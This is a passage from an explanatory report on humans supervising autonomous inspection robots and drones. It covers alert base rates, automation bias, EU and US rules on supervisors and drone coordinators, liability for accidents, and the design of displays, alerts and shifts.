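|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 34 | 143 | 177 |
| No alert | 2 | 7,021 | 7,023 |
| Total | 36 | 7,164 | 7,200 |

Only about one alert in five is real, although the software is not especially inaccurate. Sound readings outnumber faulty ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate on sound readings produces most of the alerts. Good maintenance makes faults rarer, which makes each alert less likely to be real. If only one reading in 5,000 showed a fault, there would be one or two faulty readings a month and still about 144 false alerts, so only about one alert in a hundred would be real.

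The table counts readings, so there may be far fewer faults. A loose joint that stays hot all night appears in all four rounds, so the 36 faulty readings could come from nine joints. Repeated rounds help if the misses are random, since the chance of missing the same joint twice would be one in 400. But if the joint is below the software's temperature limit, or a bracket hides it from the camera, the software will miss it every time. False alerts can also repeat. If one reflective panel causes 40 of them, moving the camera may get rid of them all.

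The robot raises about six alerts a night. Reviewing them takes half an hour if the reviewer spends five minutes on each, checking it against earlier nights and perhaps ordering another picture. Looking at all 240 readings would take two hours. With the ten-minute call for help, each robot needs 40 minutes of a person's time a night. One person could supervise 12 robots if busy all night, or eight if busy 70% of the time. With eight robots, the reviewer would see about 47 alerts a night, 38 of them false.

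A reviewer in that position learns to expect that the next alert will be false, and is usually right. If this leads them to dismiss one real alert in ten, they will lose about three faulty readings per robot each month, more than the two the software missed. The software and reviewer together would then catch about 31 of the 36. A higher alert limit would reduce the false alerts, but some real faults would then raise no alert at all. (How to design alerts that people respond to is a separate matter.)

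The two missed readings are among the 7,023 that raised no alert. A reviewer who checked a random tenth of these for 30 seconds each would spend nearly six hours a month and find a missed fault about twice a year. Random checks are much better at finding common problems, such as a dirty lens. To find missed faults, a reviewer would do better to check readings just below the limit and joints that are warmer than their neighbours.

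### When people rely on the software's answer

*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without adequate checking. At the substation, a supervisor might send a technician to a joint because the software flagged it, although the picture plainly shows a reflection, or ignore a visibly discoloured joint because the software did not flag it.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 46 right and 76 wrong. People who could see the model's suggestions did much better than unaided people on the questions it got right. On the questions it got wrong, where human judgement was most needed, they did no better than unaided people and adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not.

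People did not show this pattern when they answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. An inspection reviewer could work similarly, first noting whether a joint looks warmer than its neighbours and only then checking whether the software flagged it.

Explanations do not reliably prevent overreliance on AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked facts with an AI assistant tended to rely too much on its verdict when it came with evidence and reasoning, or with a statement of its confidence. Showing them two contrasting verdicts seemed to help.

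Neither experiment involved inspectors or thermal images. The students in the drone simulation by Wohleber and colleagues instead drifted towards ignoring the software's recommendations. An inspection reviewer could easily make both mistakes in one night. Because four out of five alerts are false, the reviewer learns to distrust them, and because more than 99.9% of the readings without an alert are sound, the reviewer learns to trust those readings. Both habits are reasonable on average, but either can cause the reviewer to miss a fault.

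Specialists in non-destructive testing (examining materials without damaging them) have encountered similar problems. *Automation in non-destructive testing* warns that measures meant to prevent errors, including automatic aids for finding and sizing defects, can introduce new risks.

Feedback may help reviewers judge better. *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability* describes a training tool that showed inspectors their hits, misses and false calls after each image. Detection improved quickly, but only nine inspectors took part, and the paper calls for confirmation. At a working substation, a technician can tell a reviewer whether an alert was real, but usually nobody can tell them which faults they missed. To get feedback on misses, reviewers would need practice images with known answers.

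### A correct reading with the wrong explanation

An accurate reading can still mislead. The engineer Daniela Shchegelskaya describes a correct vibration reading that turned out to come from roadworks. Testing the sensor would not have revealed the cause, because the sensor was working.

Such a case doesn't fit clearly into the table of alerts. The vibration was real, so the software would have been right to report it, but a maintenance manager would call it a false alert because the machine had no fault. Anyone testing detection software therefore has to specify whether such an alert counts as correct or false.

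Suppose the substation robot records unusual vibration at a cooling fan. The reviewer can check whether the neighbouring fans are also shaking, whether the vibration stops when the fan does, and whether it occurs only during working hours. If all the fans shake only between eight and five, the cause is probably outside the substation, such as nearby construction. A local technician who drove past the diggers on the way in might have recognised the cause at once, but a reviewer 200 kilometres away has to think to ask about work nearby.

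A reviewer who has blamed the roadworks may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss every vibration alert until the road is finished, including one caused by a worn bearing. Such an explanation should have an end date, and somebody should check that the vibration stops when the roadworks do.

### What certifying bodies leave to a surveyor

Ship classification societies, which certify that ships meet technical standards, have had to decide how far a robot can replace an inspector. Their surveyors traditionally examine important parts of the hull from within arm's reach. That can mean climbing high inside a cargo tank, so drones and crawling robots are an attractive alternative.

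The International Association of Classification Societies sets minimum requirements for its members. Its rules for hull surveys allow remote inspection in place of a close-up examination if it provides the information a close-up examination normally would. An outside company that operates the robot needs approval from the member society, and one of that society's surveyors has to attend and witness the work.

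The rules cover most of the checks the substation's reviewer has to make. The structure must be clean enough, and visibility good enough, for a meaningful examination. The society must be satisfied with the method for locating the robot on the structure, and the surveyor must be satisfied with how the pictures are presented. The surveyor and the robot's operator also need good two-way communication so the surveyor can ask for a closer look.

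The surveyor still judges what the pictures mean. If they reveal damage or deterioration that needs attention, the surveyor may require a traditional survey without the robot. The association has separate requirements for remote surveys, in which the surveyor is not on board. These surveys must provide a level of assurance equivalent to a survey in person.

Non-destructive testing divides the work in much the same way. *Human-in-the-Loop* accepts that AI can process data and reduce some errors, but leaves ultimate responsibility with a person. It recommends supporting that person with training, explainable systems and a deliberate division of tasks.

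An electricity company could borrow the structure of the ship rules, although they don't apply to it. The substation robot could carry out the routine examination, while a qualified engineer could approve the inspection points and image quality beforehand and decide what any suspected damage means. The ship surveyor is on site and can go and look, a safeguard that would be expensive to copy. The substation's reviewer has to decide from a distance whether a doubtful picture justifies sending somebody out at night.

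## What does the law require of supervisors?

The ship rules govern how people judge what a robot has found. Most other law on remote supervision is meant to prevent the robot from hurting anyone. A substation robot could comply with that law even if it missed every hot joint, provided it never collided with a technician.

A European regulation on machinery and an American proposal on drones come closest to a legal description of the supervisor's job. Both give the supervisor surprisingly little control over the machine.

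### A European rule for machines that move by themselves

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces a 2006 directive and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. As of 29 May 2026, lawmakers had amended it once, to deal with goods needed in a crisis, and had not changed its rules on supervision.

The regulation covers design and construction, so most of its duties fall on manufacturers. It does not specify how often a supervisor must check the screen. Member states may add rules to protect workers who use machines, and a supervisor's personal duties will mostly come from those rules and from the employer.

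An operating organisation can also take on a manufacturer's duties, for example by building a robot for its own use or substantially modifying one. Software that doubled the substation robot's walking speed might count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer had not planned for the change and the robot then needed new protective devices.

The regulation distinguishes drivers from supervisors. A *driver* is responsible for a machine's movement and may guide it by remote control. A *supervisor* is responsible for overseeing autonomous mobile machinery, which has a mode that ensures all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent interaction. The person in the substation's control room would therefore be a supervisor for most of the night, but a driver when backing the robot out of a gap.

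The supervisor works through a *supervisory function*, which the regulation defines as "remote non permanent surveillance" using a device that receives information or alerts and can send limited orders. The words "non permanent" allow the supervisor to look away, so management by exception seems legal as long as the alerts work.

### Stop, start or move to safety

Section 3.2.4 of the regulation's Annex III requires a supervisory function "where relevant", so a manufacturer first has to work out whether its robot needs one. If it does, the function must meet these conditions:

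- The information must enable the supervisor to have "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
- It must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention.
- The supervisor can order the machine only to stop, to start, or to move to a safe position and a safe state.
- These orders work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are operational.
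- The machine cannot operate when the supervisory function is not active.

The limit on orders means that a supervisor cannot take direct control of the robot through the supervisory function. The substation supervisor could send the robot back to its dock, but would have to switch it to remote control to steer it around a cable drum. Other rules apply to remote control. For example, a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, or if it detects no validation signal within a specified time. A feature like Spot's AutoReturn, which walks the robot back after its link drops, would presumably have to count as autonomous operation and meet the requirements for that mode instead.

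It is less clear whether the supervisor could order a second thermal image from another angle. That order neither stops the robot nor moves it to safety, but a manufacturer could argue that it starts a new task or goes through separate mission-planning software. The drafters seem to have been thinking about collisions rather than inspections.

Read literally, the condition about seeing the machine would also disable the stop button when the camera fails, which is when a supervisor might want it most. The drafters surely didn't intend this, but it would do less harm than it seems, because section 3.3 requires the machine's control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor has ordered an action. If the supervisor sends the robot to its dock and a technician is standing in the way, the robot still has to protect the technician.

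The regulation also requires an autonomous machine either to work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. The machine must do both if the risks require it. A substation has a fence, but technicians go inside the fence, so the robot would probably need to detect them.

The machine must not operate without an active supervisory function. This rule is hardest to apply when the radio link drops, because the regulation does not define "active". On a strict reading, a supervisor who can receive nothing has no active function, so the robot must stop, and letting it carry on until it needs an answer would be illegal. On a looser reading, the function stays active during a short gap, since the surveillance does not have to be permanent. An unattended mission raises a similar problem, because the function could be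 working in an empty control room. The regulation requires a working function and does not expressly require anyone to be at the screen, but alerts that call for a supervisor's intervention make little sense if no supervisor is there to receive them.

### Is a "complete and accurate view" possible?

The requirement applies to the information, which must *enable* the supervisor to have a complete and accurate view. A manufacturer could therefore comply even if the supervisor looked away from the display or fell asleep. Experiments on long watches suggest that no supervisor can keep such a view in mind all night.

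That is still demanding, because cameras have blind spots and pictures arrive late. If the robot's map is off by three metres, the display may look complete but be wrong. The robot may not detect the error, and the supervisor may have no reason to suspect it.

The requirement becomes more realistic if the view only has to show enough for the supervisor to choose between the orders they can give. To decide whether to stop the robot, the supervisor needs to know where it is, whether it is moving, who is near it and whether it can reach a safe position, but not the temperature of a cable connection. A manufacturer could test the view by having people return to the screen after a break and measuring how often they choose the right order within ten seconds.

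Under the general principles of Annex III, if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer need only design the machine to come as close to it as possible. In that case "complete" is a goal, which makes the rule workable but also makes it harder to show that a manufacturer has broken it.

The duty to alert the supervisor to unforeseen situations may be harder to meet than the duty to provide a view, because software may not recognise a danger such as the spreading oil. A cautious manufacturer could have the robot report anything unusual, but the supervisor would then get many more false alerts.

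### Robots outside the regulation

Article 2 excludes means of transport by air and on water, so inspection drones and crewless boats mainly fall under aviation and maritime law. It also excludes seagoing vessels, mobile offshore units and machinery installed on board them. A legged robot stationed on a floating drilling rig would probably be exempt, while an identical robot on a platform fixed to the seabed might not be. Underwater robots are harder to classify because "on water" does not obviously describe them, though one that a ship carries and launches may count as part of the ship's machinery.

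The nuclear exclusion covers machinery designed for or used in a nuclear installation only if complying with the regulation could undermine the installation's nuclear safety. For example, a robot that had to stop whenever its supervisory function failed might block a door that staff need to close to contain contamination. The exclusion would not cover a robot that photographs pumps in an ordinary part of the site.

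### The drone pilot under current American rules

In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations governs small commercial drones and requires each flight to have a *remote pilot in command*. Under *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* (eCFR, the US government's online collection of regulations), this person is directly responsible for the drone and has final authority over its operation. The pilot must also ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard to people or property if they lose control of it "for any reason".

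A pilot who has lost control may be unable to do anything, so in practice they have to meet this duty before take-off. They might choose a route away from houses or check that the drone lands by itself if its link fails.

Flights beyond visual line of sight need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The waiver lifts the rule about keeping the drone in sight but leaves the pilot responsible. According to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from a training company, a pipeline company may have to manage 20 separate waivers to keep its inspections running.

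In November 2026 the FAA used a newer power to authorise the company Skyways to fly its autonomous V2 aircraft from a Shell facility in Gibson, Louisiana, to a Shell platform in the Gulf (dpa-AFX, 2026). The aircraft was to inspect the land along a pipeline and simulate delivering equipment to the platform. The FAA described the authorisation as the first of its kind for a flight beyond visual line of sight from the American coastline.

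The waiver's legal basis is Section 927 of a 2024 law, which lets the agency approve certain operations by waiver, without writing a new rule or granting an exemption. Like a Part 107 waiver, it permits a particular operation, so another pipeline company could cite it as an example but could not fly under it.

### From the pilot to the organisation

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace many individual permissions with general rules for flights beyond visual line of sight. The FAA (2025) published the proposal on 7 August and received more than a million comments.

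The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two new positions. An *operations supervisor* would be responsible for overall safety and security, including making sure that flights follow the rules and staff are properly trained. A *flight coordinator* would directly oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe. Neither would need an FAA pilot's certificate.

The proposed text, which Pilot Institute quotes, makes the operations supervisor directly responsible for the safety and security of every drone the organisation flies, and "the final authority" on both. Part 107 describes the pilot's role in very similar terms. But the pilot is responsible for one flight and can control it, whereas the operations supervisor is a manager who may never see the drone's video.

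The flight coordinator's job is closer to that of the supervisor in the invented substation. The FAA lists both positions as requirements for organisations with an operating certificate, which it would demand for higher-risk operations. Pilot Institute says organisations with a simpler permit need both too, and mentions an exemption from having an operations supervisor only for recreational flying.

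It is also unclear whether every flight would need a coordinator. Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance* reports that organisations would designate coordinators where the operation needs them. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that one supervisor could oversee a fleet of highly automated drones in some cases, such as when the system has passed a particular validation check. Some experts found these distinctions inconsistent.

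Inspection counts as aerial surveying under the proposal. Pilot Institute reports that a permit would cover up to 25 drones of no more than 110 pounds (50 kilograms) each and would last two years. An electricity company with a larger fleet or heavier drones would need a certificate, and with it a formal safety management system and a training programme. (The number of drones one person may oversee is a separate limit, which the FAA would assess case by case.)

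The law firm DLA Piper calls the arrangement a "corporate responsibility model" in *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Organisations would have to design their own training, keep detailed records and make sure staff are qualified and fit for duty. The FAA reasons that as drones become more autonomous, the pilot's role "has and will continue to decrease", a statement that DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) also quotes.

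That is a fair description of piloting, but monitoring does not shrink in the same way. The proposed standards for the people who do it are modest. A flight coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with the particular make and model, and another five hours every 12 months to stay current. Someone could perhaps earn those hours by watching a drone fly itself without a fault, and so get no practice at intervening.

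The limits on working time are also loose. Pilot Institute lists a maximum of 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten consecutive hours of rest in every 24 and at least one day off a week. These limits may prevent the worst exhaustion, but most laboratory studies of attention find a decline within the first hour or two, so a coordinator could start missing things long before reaching the legal limit.

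The federal government would, however, vet each coordinator for security. It could check their immigration status, look for them on watchlists and use their fingerprints to search for criminal records. It would largely leave employers responsible for coordinators' competence.

### A coordinator who cannot fly the drone

Flight coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system and would not steer the aircraft. Many companies and industry groups objected to this in their comments on the proposal, according to a later review by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). They warned that it would effectively rule out traditional control by a pilot.

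The objection has some force for inspection. Suppose a drone's picture shows what may be a crack in an insulator, partly hidden by a bracket. A pilot could move the drone a metre to the left and look again, but a coordinator could do so only if the software had a command for it, and software designers cannot anticipate every such case.

The FAA's approach is easier to defend in an emergency. A coordinator who has watched automated flights for months is likely to be a poor pilot, and a clumsy takeover beside a power line could be worse than an automatic landing. Removing the controls prevents that mistake, but it also means nobody can rescue the drone if the automatic landing fails. The manufacturer's testing therefore matters more than the coordinator's skill.

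The European rule for ground machines has a similar effect, although it reaches it by restricting the supervisory function.

| | EU Machinery Regulation | US Part 107 | US Part 108, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person watching the machine | Supervisor | Remote pilot in command | Flight coordinator |
| What that person can do | Stop it, start it or move it to safety | Fly it directly | Give high-level commands |
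| Who answers for safety | The manufacturer, for the design | The remote pilot | The organisation, through its operations supervisor |
| Pilot's certificate | Not applicable | Required | Not required |

The American column on the right may still change. An executive order called for a final rule by early April 2026, but the FAA did not send one for White House review until 10 July. Harrison (2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*) noted that its contents were not yet public. Ryan (2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*) reported on 3 December that the review was still under way, four days before Congress's deadline.

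*Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) describes Part 108 as a separate pathway alongside Part 107, so the role of remote pilot would remain. But the proposal would end new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight, and DLA Piper reports that it gives companies with existing waivers no clear way to move to the new system. Industry associations asked the FAA to recognise those companies' safety records.

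### The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Whether this covers an inspection robot depends on what its AI does. The high-risk category includes AI that is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Software that only reads gauges for a monthly maintenance report is probably outside the category, but software that a power company relies on to catch dangerous overheating might be inside it, because a missed fault could endanger people.

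The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses like these. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They also agreed to stop the Act from applying directly to machinery and to let the European Commission add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation. Different laws could therefore govern the robot's walking and its fault detection.

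### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame the nearest human when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, she argues, the human operator takes the moral and legal blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

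One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying. They made serious errors, but they had to take over suddenly with unreliable instruments, and they had little practice at high altitude because the automation had done most of the flying. Elish argues that an account ending with "pilot error" leaves out the people who designed that situation.

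A human supervisor can be convicted after a fatal accident even when the company is not charged. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was streaming a television programme on a phone. It was the first death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber's safety procedures, its poor oversight of its drivers and its failure to guard against complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

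The case only partly fits Elish's argument, because the driver could have stayed off the phone and watched the road. The driver could not control the software's mistakes or Uber's decision to have one person in the car instead of two. Boeing is a more direct counterexample. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, some early commentary blamed the pilots, but Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Elish's cases are good evidence that blame can fall on the nearest human, but they were not a random sample of accidents, so they cannot establish how often it does.

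Inspection robots could make the problem worse because they record so much. Suppose a supervisor monitors eight robots and gets 47 alerts a night, 38 of them false. At 3.12 one morning, they dismiss a real alert about a joint after four seconds. The joint fails the next day and injures a technician. The log shows the time of the alert, the supervisor's name and how long they took to dismiss it. The decision to give one person eight robots may be recorded only in the minutes of a budget meeting, which an investigator would have to look for.

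Even a good safety rule can make it easier to blame the supervisor. If a manufacturer has certified that its display gives a complete and accurate view, a lawyer can ask why the supervisor did not see the danger.

### The case for holding organisations liable

The operating organisation chooses how many robots each person supervises, how long shifts last, which alerts sound and how often supervisors practise taking control. The supervisor usually controls none of these. Lapses of attention on a quiet night are also predictable, so punishing one tired supervisor does little to prevent another's lapse.

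Liability can change an organisation's decisions. In an invented example, a second night supervisor costs €80,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a €5 million accident from 3% to 1%. That lowers the expected loss by €100,000 a year, so an organisation that has to pay for accidents would save money by hiring the supervisor. If others bore half the loss, the organisation's own expected loss would fall by only €50,000, and it would have a financial reason not to hire the supervisor.

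An organisation can also buy insurance and compensate an injured person, which few supervisors could afford to do.

Many legal systems make employers pay for harm that employees negligently cause at work. However, a court usually has to find the employee negligent first, so the supervisor may still take the blame even though the employer pays. The injured person can avoid blaming the supervisor by claiming that the organisation itself was negligent, for example because it assigned too many robots to one person. This is often harder to prove, because the organisation holds the necessary evidence about staffing and training.

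Sometimes the manufacturer should pay instead. A new EU directive on product liability covers software as well as hardware and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured technician would have to prove that a defect in the robot caused the injury, but not that its manufacturer was careless. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, so the electricity company could not use it to claim for a burnt-out transformer.

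The main argument against holding only organisations liable is that supervisors also make choices. Someone who disables an alarm to watch a film should not be able to blame the staffing plan. European aviation law has a principle called "just culture", under which front-line staff should not be punished for actions and decisions that match their experience and training, but can be for gross negligence or deliberate violations. This principle would probably protect the supervisor who dismissed one real alert among dozens of false ones. It also encourages people to report their own mistakes, which an organisation needs to know about to fix their causes.

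Part 108 shifts some responsibility to the organisation, but it also gives one person, the operations supervisor, final authority over all the aircraft. The supervisor has that authority in practice if they can ground the drones and hire more coordinators. But if senior managers control the budget and the flight schedule, the supervisor could become the next person blamed for other people's decisions.

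## What helps supervisors stay aware?

The operating organisation controls most of the remedies for lost awareness, because it buys the software and draws up the rota. It can improve the screen, monitor the supervisor's attention, or change how supervisors work and practise. It can also design missions that stay safe when nobody is paying attention, which makes the other remedies less urgent.

### Showing what the robot intends

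When the substation robot leaves its path, a supervisor who has only the video must guess why. In 2014, Jessie Chen and other US Army researchers proposed that displays show what the robot is doing and plans to do, why, and the predicted result. They call this *transparency*, and the three kinds of information match the three parts of situational awareness. At the substation, the screen might read: "Detouring left. Water on path. Will reach point 31 one minute late, with enough battery to finish."

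*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews the Army's experiments. In one, people watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of a small robot that carried a squad's supplies. They understood the robot's behaviour better, and were better at predicting what would happen to it, when the display showed predictions as well as plans and reasons. This did not increase their workload. The gain was modest, since the display accounted for only about 6% of the differences in understanding. Adding information about the robot's uncertainty did not help further.

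Extra detail can also do harm. In another Army simulation, a program called RoboLeader recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles. People were less complacent and chose better routes when the recommendation came with a reason, such as dense fog ahead. But the benefit disappeared when the message also gave the age of the information, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". A busy reader could take that to mean that the fog was reported an hour ago or that it was an hour away. In a second experiment, where people also had information about the alternative route, the reasons seemed to hurt complacent people more than they helped anyone.

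An inspection supervisor most needs help when the software is wrong, and the evidence on what helps then is mixed. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), a program recommended plans for a team of uncrewed vehicles and was wrong in three of eight missions. People performed better as the display became more transparent, without taking longer or working harder.

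*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports results for correct and incorrect advice separately. In the experiment, 131 students each decided 200 times whether to accept a program's choice of vehicle, which was correct 75% of the time. When the display showed more of the program's calculations, students accepted more of the correct advice but rejected no more of the incorrect advice, although the mistakes were visible in the calculations. Confidence labels made no difference overall, because students accepted more advice of both kinds when it was labelled "highly confident" and less when it was labelled "somewhat confident".

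A substation display should therefore help the supervisor check the joint itself as well as the software's reasoning. It could show the highlighted joint beside its two neighbours and its picture from the previous round. A supervisor who sees the same bright spot on all three joints has a reason to suspect a reflection, regardless of the software's result.

### Summarising the scene

A supervisor returning from another task may have to study a map, a video and several sensor readings to work out what has changed. Software can condense these into a few scores. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* tested scores from 0 to 1 for radiation, noise in the robot's laser readings, and signs of human activity. Participants had five minutes to find victims at a simulated disaster site while also comparing pairs of drawings. Each participant did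 this once with the scores and once without.

With the scores, the 14 people in the analysis switched control modes sooner after something changed, found the work less demanding, and trusted their own awareness more. They did not find significantly more victims. The researchers compared 12 measures without correcting for chance findings, and none of the three improvements would remain statistically significant under the strictest common correction. People's trust in their own awareness can also rise without any gain in knowledge.

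A three-second warning sound played each time a score rose, so it may explain some of the faster switching. It also slowed some participants, who waited for it to finish before acting. The researchers suggest a vibrating joystick instead.

A score can cover only what its designers thought to measure. At the substation, a "liquid on the ground" score could draw attention to the dark patch beside the transformer, but a score for human activity would not. The supervisor also needs easy access to the original picture, because a score of 0.8 doesn't show whether the patch is oil or rain.

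### What a request for help should contain

If a robot signals only "Mission paused", the supervisor has to find out why. A good request for help includes what happened, what the robot has tried, the deadline for answering, and what will happen if nobody answers.

| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | 02:14: stopped before point 31. A cable drum blocks the path. |
| What the robot tried | Checked both sides. Neither gap is wide enough. |
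| What follows without an answer | The robot takes the other path and skips points 31 to 36. |
| Deadline | 02:24 |

The first two parts save the supervisor from having to work out what happened in the last few minutes. The other two help the supervisor judge whether it is sensible to do nothing, since someone examining a difficult image may prefer to lose six points and send the robot back later. A clock time is safer than "in 10 minutes", which is misleading if the supervisor reads the message late.

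The RoboLeader experiment supports giving a reason, but the complete four-part request is a design proposal that has not been tested. The robot may have misidentified the obstacle, so the request should include a picture. Supervisors may also stop answering if the robot usually manages without an answer after the deadline, so somebody should review unanswered requests.

### Alerts and queues

Designers have to decide whether software should err towards false alarms or towards misses. Earlier research suggested that false alarms do more harm, because people stop believing the alerts. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which people were instead better at scanning for targets when the RoboLeader software tended to raise false alarms than when it tended to miss problems. They could check a false alarm with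 a glance at the map. With the miss-prone version they had to keep watching the map themselves, and so they knew more about it.

At the substation, a supervisor takes five minutes to check each alert, so every false alarm wastes five minutes. The eight robots together raise 47 alerts a night, which take nearly four hours to check. If a side-by-side display of the joint, its neighbours and its earlier pictures cut each check to two minutes, the total would fall to about an hour and a half.

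When several requests arrive together, software can rank them by the latest time the supervisor could start each one and still meet its deadline. This is the deadline minus the time the request takes to handle.

| Request, in order of arrival | Time left | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked legged robot | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | In 50 minutes |
| Possible oil leak | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | In 15 minutes |
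| Drone that cannot land by itself | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | In 3 minutes |

A supervisor who handled these three jobs in order of arrival would lose the drone before finishing with the first robot. If the software ranks the jobs by how soon each must start, all three fit. If two jobs cannot both fit, the software also needs a priority based on which failure would be worse, and a person has to set it beforehand.

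A queue helps only with problems that have been added to it, and in the simulation by Cummings and Mitchell, most of the waiting came from problems that nobody had noticed. An empty queue may even reassure a supervisor whose robot is photographing the wrong transformers.

### Monitoring the supervisor

Software could in principle detect that a supervisor's awareness is slipping and warn the supervisor or a colleague. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, fitted 31 people with sensors for brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. The participants spent 24 minutes managing a simulated aircraft's fuel, radios and autopilot. About every two minutes, the simulation stopped for 18 yes-or-no questions about the situation and what would happen next.

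A model combining all the sensors explained 41% of the variation in awareness scores on trials held back for testing. Its average error was 0.60 standard deviations, about a quarter lower than the 0.82 for models trained on shuffled scores. A model using only scalp electrodes and an eye tracker did about as well.

These figures may overstate how well the models would work in a control room. Every participant's data went into both the fitting and the testing, so the study did not test the models on new people. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring trials, so a test trial shared part of its score with trials used for fitting. Smith and colleagues accept that the predictions may not yet be useful for intervening during real work. The electrodes are slow to attach and sensitive to movement, and the study excluded anyone who needed glasses to read the screen.

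Attune, the tool that prompts people to explain why their eyes moved, produces an *attention profile*, a summary of what tends to attract a particular supervisor's gaze. Designers could use this profile to adjust the display or the robots' behaviour. Zhou and colleagues tried Attune with 12 novices, who each watched eight minutes of recorded video from two robots. A language model grouped their explanations into patterns, which the participants then corrected.

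Participants tended to look across at the other robot when it was handling objects, but looked less often than expected when it was driving or idle. One reported feeling bored when a robot got stuck. This is a good reason to add an alarm, since supervisors may lose interest in a stuck robot when it most needs help.

People who watched the same type of scene agreed much more about which actions drew their attention than the whole group did. An attention profile may therefore describe the video as much as the person. Participants also had to talk aloud while watching, which may have changed where they looked. One participant could not tell whether the replay restored a memory or created a false one. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether adapting a display to someone's profile improves supervision.

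Both methods also collect intimate data about an employee. A record of brain activity or gaze could reveal fatigue or illness, and after an accident a lawyer could use it to argue that the supervisor was not looking. Even an inaccurate awareness score might seem objective to a manager deciding whom to promote.

Some of Attune's participants raised privacy concerns, and Zhou and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data for workplace surveillance. They recommend deleting the data after the calibration session and setting clear limits on access, retention and sharing. Consent is harder to secure because employees may not feel free to refuse a manager. A fair trial would let supervisors decline without penalty, show them their own data, and keep individual scores away from anyone who decides their pay.

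### Shorter watches

A simple response to the vigilance decrement is to change the person or the task before attention falls very far, as airport security does. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that the EU lets screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time.

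The best clue from real checkpoints is a study in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high, described in CASRA's *Science Security* (2018). CASRA, a Swiss security research centre, considered it unclear whether performance declines in X-ray screening as it usually does in other watching tasks. The 20-minute limit is therefore a precaution and has not been shown to be the best length.

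Applying baggage screeners' 20-minute rotation to the whole of a robot supervisor's job could backfire. A screener can judge the next suitcase without knowing anything about the last one, but a supervisor needs to know why a robot took a detour an hour ago. In the air traffic study that Thompson and colleagues cite, errors were most frequent in the first 15 minutes after a controller took over. A supervisor who changed places every 20 minutes would spend three quarters of the shift in those first 15 minutes, compared with an eighth for one who changed every two hours.

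Image checking resembles baggage screening. A supervisor could check images for 20 minutes, return to monitoring the map and the robots, and later start another batch. This rotates the tasks without a handover. Two supervisors on duty could also swap roles every two hours, but this requires a second salary and a few minutes' briefing at each swap.

### Other work during quiet periods

A secondary task can keep a supervisor awake and give them a reason to stay at the desk. The evidence for this is weak. The runner-up in the four-hour drone experiment did well despite his distractions, but he had chosen them himself.

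The choice of task probably matters. Writing up the night's findings or comparing a joint's temperature over several months suits the job, because the supervisor can stop at any moment and may learn something about the site. A project with its own deadline is riskier. Even relevant work can be too absorbing, as it was for the participants who lost track of their drones while perfecting the schedule. An alarm still has to interrupt whatever the supervisor is doing.

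### Driving and rehearsing failures

Regular manual driving helps prevent the loss of skill, which a more informative screen cannot do. There is little direct evidence on how much practice an inspection supervisor needs. The semantics study cites an experiment in which people guided a group of robots to a meeting point without an overhead view. Participants with several hours of training did better and gave fewer commands.

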